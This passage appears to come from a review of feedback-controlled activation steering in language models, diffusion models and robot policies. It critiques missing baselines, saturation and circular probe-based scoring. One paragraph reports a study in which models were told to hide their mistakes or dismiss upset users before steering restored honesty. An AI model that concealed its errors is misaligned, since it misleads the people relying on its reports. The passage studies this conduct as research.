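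The hindsight constant gave each prompt the loop's average strength and still fell 8.3 points short. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from adjusting the strength during the response. That is plausible, but a fixed schedule also changes the strength during the response, and they did not test one. The controller's first command, which depends only on the unsteered model, predicted 71% of the variation in later commands. Replaying those predictions as a fixed schedule would show how much the later measurements contributed.

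### Where feedback lost or broke the output

On LLaDA-MoE, another diffusion model, a constant correction strength did better than feedback. It produced a gap of 25.6 points, compared with 23.3 for feedback. The difference was small but larger than chance would explain. Neither method produced any invalid responses.

Hashmi and colleagues suggest that a single strength suited all the prompts on this model. Saturation may also explain the loss. They capped the controller's strength at 2, and it was at that cap 72% of the time, averaging 1.81. The fixed correction always had a strength of 2, so the loop was close to a slightly weaker fixed correction. Raising the cap to 3 increased the loop's gap to 27.0 points but made 9.8% of responses invalid.

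On Dream-7B, the controller's correction was limited to 1, which kept every response valid, and it stayed at that limit throughout. The gap rose from 3.3 to 7.5 points. The two kinds of per-prompt constant gave 7.5 and 7.6, as expected, since the measurements never changed the controller's correction. For the same reason, this result is little evidence about whether feedback does better than a fixed correction.

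The loop also had mixed results when Hashmi and colleagues targeted other groups on LLaDA-8B. For two groups, it produced larger gaps than the tuned constant (22.3 points against 12.8, and 31.8 against 25.8). For three others, it made 60%, 94% and 96% of responses invalid, and the researchers count these as failures.

### How scoring changed the result

The order of the answer options had a large effect on the loop's gap. In the main test, the gap was 39.5 points when the targeted group was option A but averaged only 5.3 when the group was B or C. A test that used only one order could have produced a large gap or a small one, so testers need to rotate the options.

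The loop's lead also depended on the rule for reading answers. In the group where the loop's gap was 31.8 points, the scoring software rejected 19.0% of the tuned constant's responses, many of which stated a clear answer in a sentence instead of starting with a letter. Accepting such sentences reduced the rejected share to 7.5% and raised the constant's gap from 25.8 to 30.8 points. The loop's figures stayed the same, so its lead shrank from 6 points to 1.

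Keeping broken responses in the total can also mislead when the starting gap is negative. On a second set of questions, about stigmatized groups, the unsteered model preferred the unbiased answer, and the gap was −44.3 points. One of the rival steering methods broke every response, so its gap was zero, which looked like a shift of 44.3 points toward bias.

Feedback shifted the gap on those questions by 83.8 points, compared with 62.6 for the tuned constant and 41.8 for the matched one. Breakage alone can't produce a shift that large. However, the loop worked almost as well on versions of the questions that didn't mention a group. The loop controlled which answer the model gave, but the experiment doesn't show that it changed how the model treats particular groups.

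Hashmi and colleagues also ran the loop in reverse, with a setpoint of zero for the probability of the targeted answer. The reversed loop reduced the gap from 1.8 to 0.2 points with 1.8% invalid responses, while a matched constant correction left a gap of 2.2. There was little bias to remove, and the differences could have been due to chance. The test shows that the reversed loop did not create a large bias in the opposite direction, but it does not show that the loop could correct a serious bias.

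### What token-by-token models lack

Because a masked diffusion model keeps predicting the same answer until it commits, each new reading shows how the last correction affected that answer.

In an ordinary model, the next reading is taken at a different token in a longer text. If a toxicity score falls, the correction may have worked, or the sentence may just have reached a harmless word. A system could recompute the same token at several correction strengths before sampling it, but each attempt would require another pass through the model, whereas diffusion models make repeated passes anyway.

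Feedback on ordinary models therefore has to control properties that extend over many tokens. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared a constant correction with two rules that read each token's activation and corrected it only if it fell on the wrong side of a boundary. They told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B to hide their mistakes or dismiss upset users, then used steering to restore honesty and compassion. All three methods used the same direction, with the strength tuned separately for each.

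A separate language model judged the responses. On Llama, every method raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100 while keeping the text coherent. The constant correction reduced the models' general abilities most and caused more repetition in long conversations. Measuring each token seems to have reduced side effects more than it improved honesty. The study didn't match the methods' average correction strengths, and, as with the probe-scaled vector on Qwen 2.5, the benefit may come just from not correcting tokens that were already good.

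A fixed correction can also reduce side effects by stopping early. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and preserved more of the model's general ability. The effect can last because each token influences the next. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal.

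Zhu and Zhu tested two methods on one model, OLMo 3 7B, that adapt the correction's strength as the model writes. These methods changed the target behavior more in several tasks but did not consistently do better on both behavior and general ability. Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths for their brief fixed correction, each ten times the last, so finer tuning might change the ranking. Even so, the brief fixed correction performs well enough that tests of feedback should include it for comparison.

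### Steering a robot arm

Babu and colleagues tested feedback on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Their method, CTRL-STEER, adjusts steering strength during a task to make the robot's arm move higher or faster. One version uses a PID controller, and the other uses a controller trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for moving higher or faster and for completing the task.

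Strong fixed steering often overcorrected. In one example, the arm lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of a microwave. In others, the arm moved so abruptly that it knocked over nearby objects. Babu and colleagues also describe oscillation under fixed steering, but they report no measure of it.

The main experiments used OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, on four sets of simulated tasks. The table averages the four sets.

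| Steering | Tasks completed, height steering | Average height | Tasks completed, speed steering | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Constant 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 m | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Constant 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Constant 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

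The controllers preserved task success but hardly changed the movement. Average speed stayed near 14 cm/s, although the PID controller's target was 30 cm/s. A weak constant correction did about as well as the controllers.

Babu and colleagues argue that averages hide the effect because the arm has to stay low and slow while it grasps objects, so they prefer a measure that counts only height above a threshold. Averaged over the four sets, this measure rose by about 2% with PID and 6% with a constant of 10, which completed as many tasks as PID. The learned controller completed more tasks than the unsteered model. Its training rewarded task completion, so the improvement may come from that extra training rather than from better control of height or speed.

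A second set of tasks, from the BridgeData V2 collection, gave clearer evidence of steering. The learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and the completion rate from 40% to 48.9%. A constant of 20 raised the speed further, to 25.2 cm/s, but only 14.9% of tasks succeeded. For height, both controllers kept the arm raised about as much as the constant did, and they completed 46% and 47.6% of tasks, compared with 12.5% for the constant. But 20 was the only constant reported for these tasks, and it had already proved too strong in the main experiments. Without a weaker constant or one matched to the controllers' average, the results can't show how much feedback contributed.

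### When one probe both selects and scores

An evaluation is circular if it judges a loop by the same signal that the loop controls. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*. They built an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B endlessly continues *Typhoon*, Joseph Conrad's novella about a ship in a storm. An artist rated the storminess of each of the novella's 529 paragraphs, and the generated story had to follow the same rise and fall.

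In the adaptive version, the model writes eight continuations at each step, using a different steering setting for each. A probe trained on the artist's ratings scores all eight, and the system keeps the one closest to the target. The static version writes one continuation, using the setting that came closest to that target in earlier tests.

When the same probe scored the finished stories, its scores correlated with the target at 0.96 for adaptive steering, 0.80 for static steering, and 0.36 for prompting the model to write at the required intensity. The adaptive figure is partly a result of using this probe to select the continuations. For example, all eight continuations might have a true intensity of 0.5 when the target is 0.6. If the probe's errors are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, the score closest to the target will miss it by only about 0.02 on average, although every continuation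 is 0.1 away.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and had the artist rate 156 generated passages in shuffled order. The artist's ratings correlated with the target at 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting. This is good evidence that adaptive steering controlled the storminess of the text, although the only rater had also supplied the probe's training data. Wei and colleagues don't report a correlation with human ratings for fixed steering, so this result doesn't show that feedback worked better. Adaptive steering also had eight continuations to choose from at each step instead of one.

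Following the target closely did not make the stories good. A language model judged 58% of adaptive passages degenerate, meaning they repeated themselves, left the story's setting or switched to the voice of an AI assistant. The share was 65% with static steering, 50% without steering and 44% with prompting.

Wei and colleagues then built probes and steering vectors for degeneration itself. The probe scored the text as cleaner under strong steering at the middle layers, but the language model judge found the opposite. When the story so far was already degenerate, the judge rated 83% of unsteered continuations clean, compared with 78% at the weakest steering strength and 10% at the strongest. Choosing settings by the probe's scores would therefore have made the text much worse.

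Using the probe to reject bad passages worked better. Wei and colleagues gave the model contexts that already contained degenerate text and sampled up to eight continuations, stopping when the probe accepted one. This raised the share of continuations the judge rated clean by 14.6 percentage points, while constant gentle steering raised it by 1.8, which could be chance. The judge is not fully independent of the probe, because its labels helped select the probe's training data. Adding the steering vector to the retries gave no further improvement, so the gain came from detecting bad passages and sampling again.
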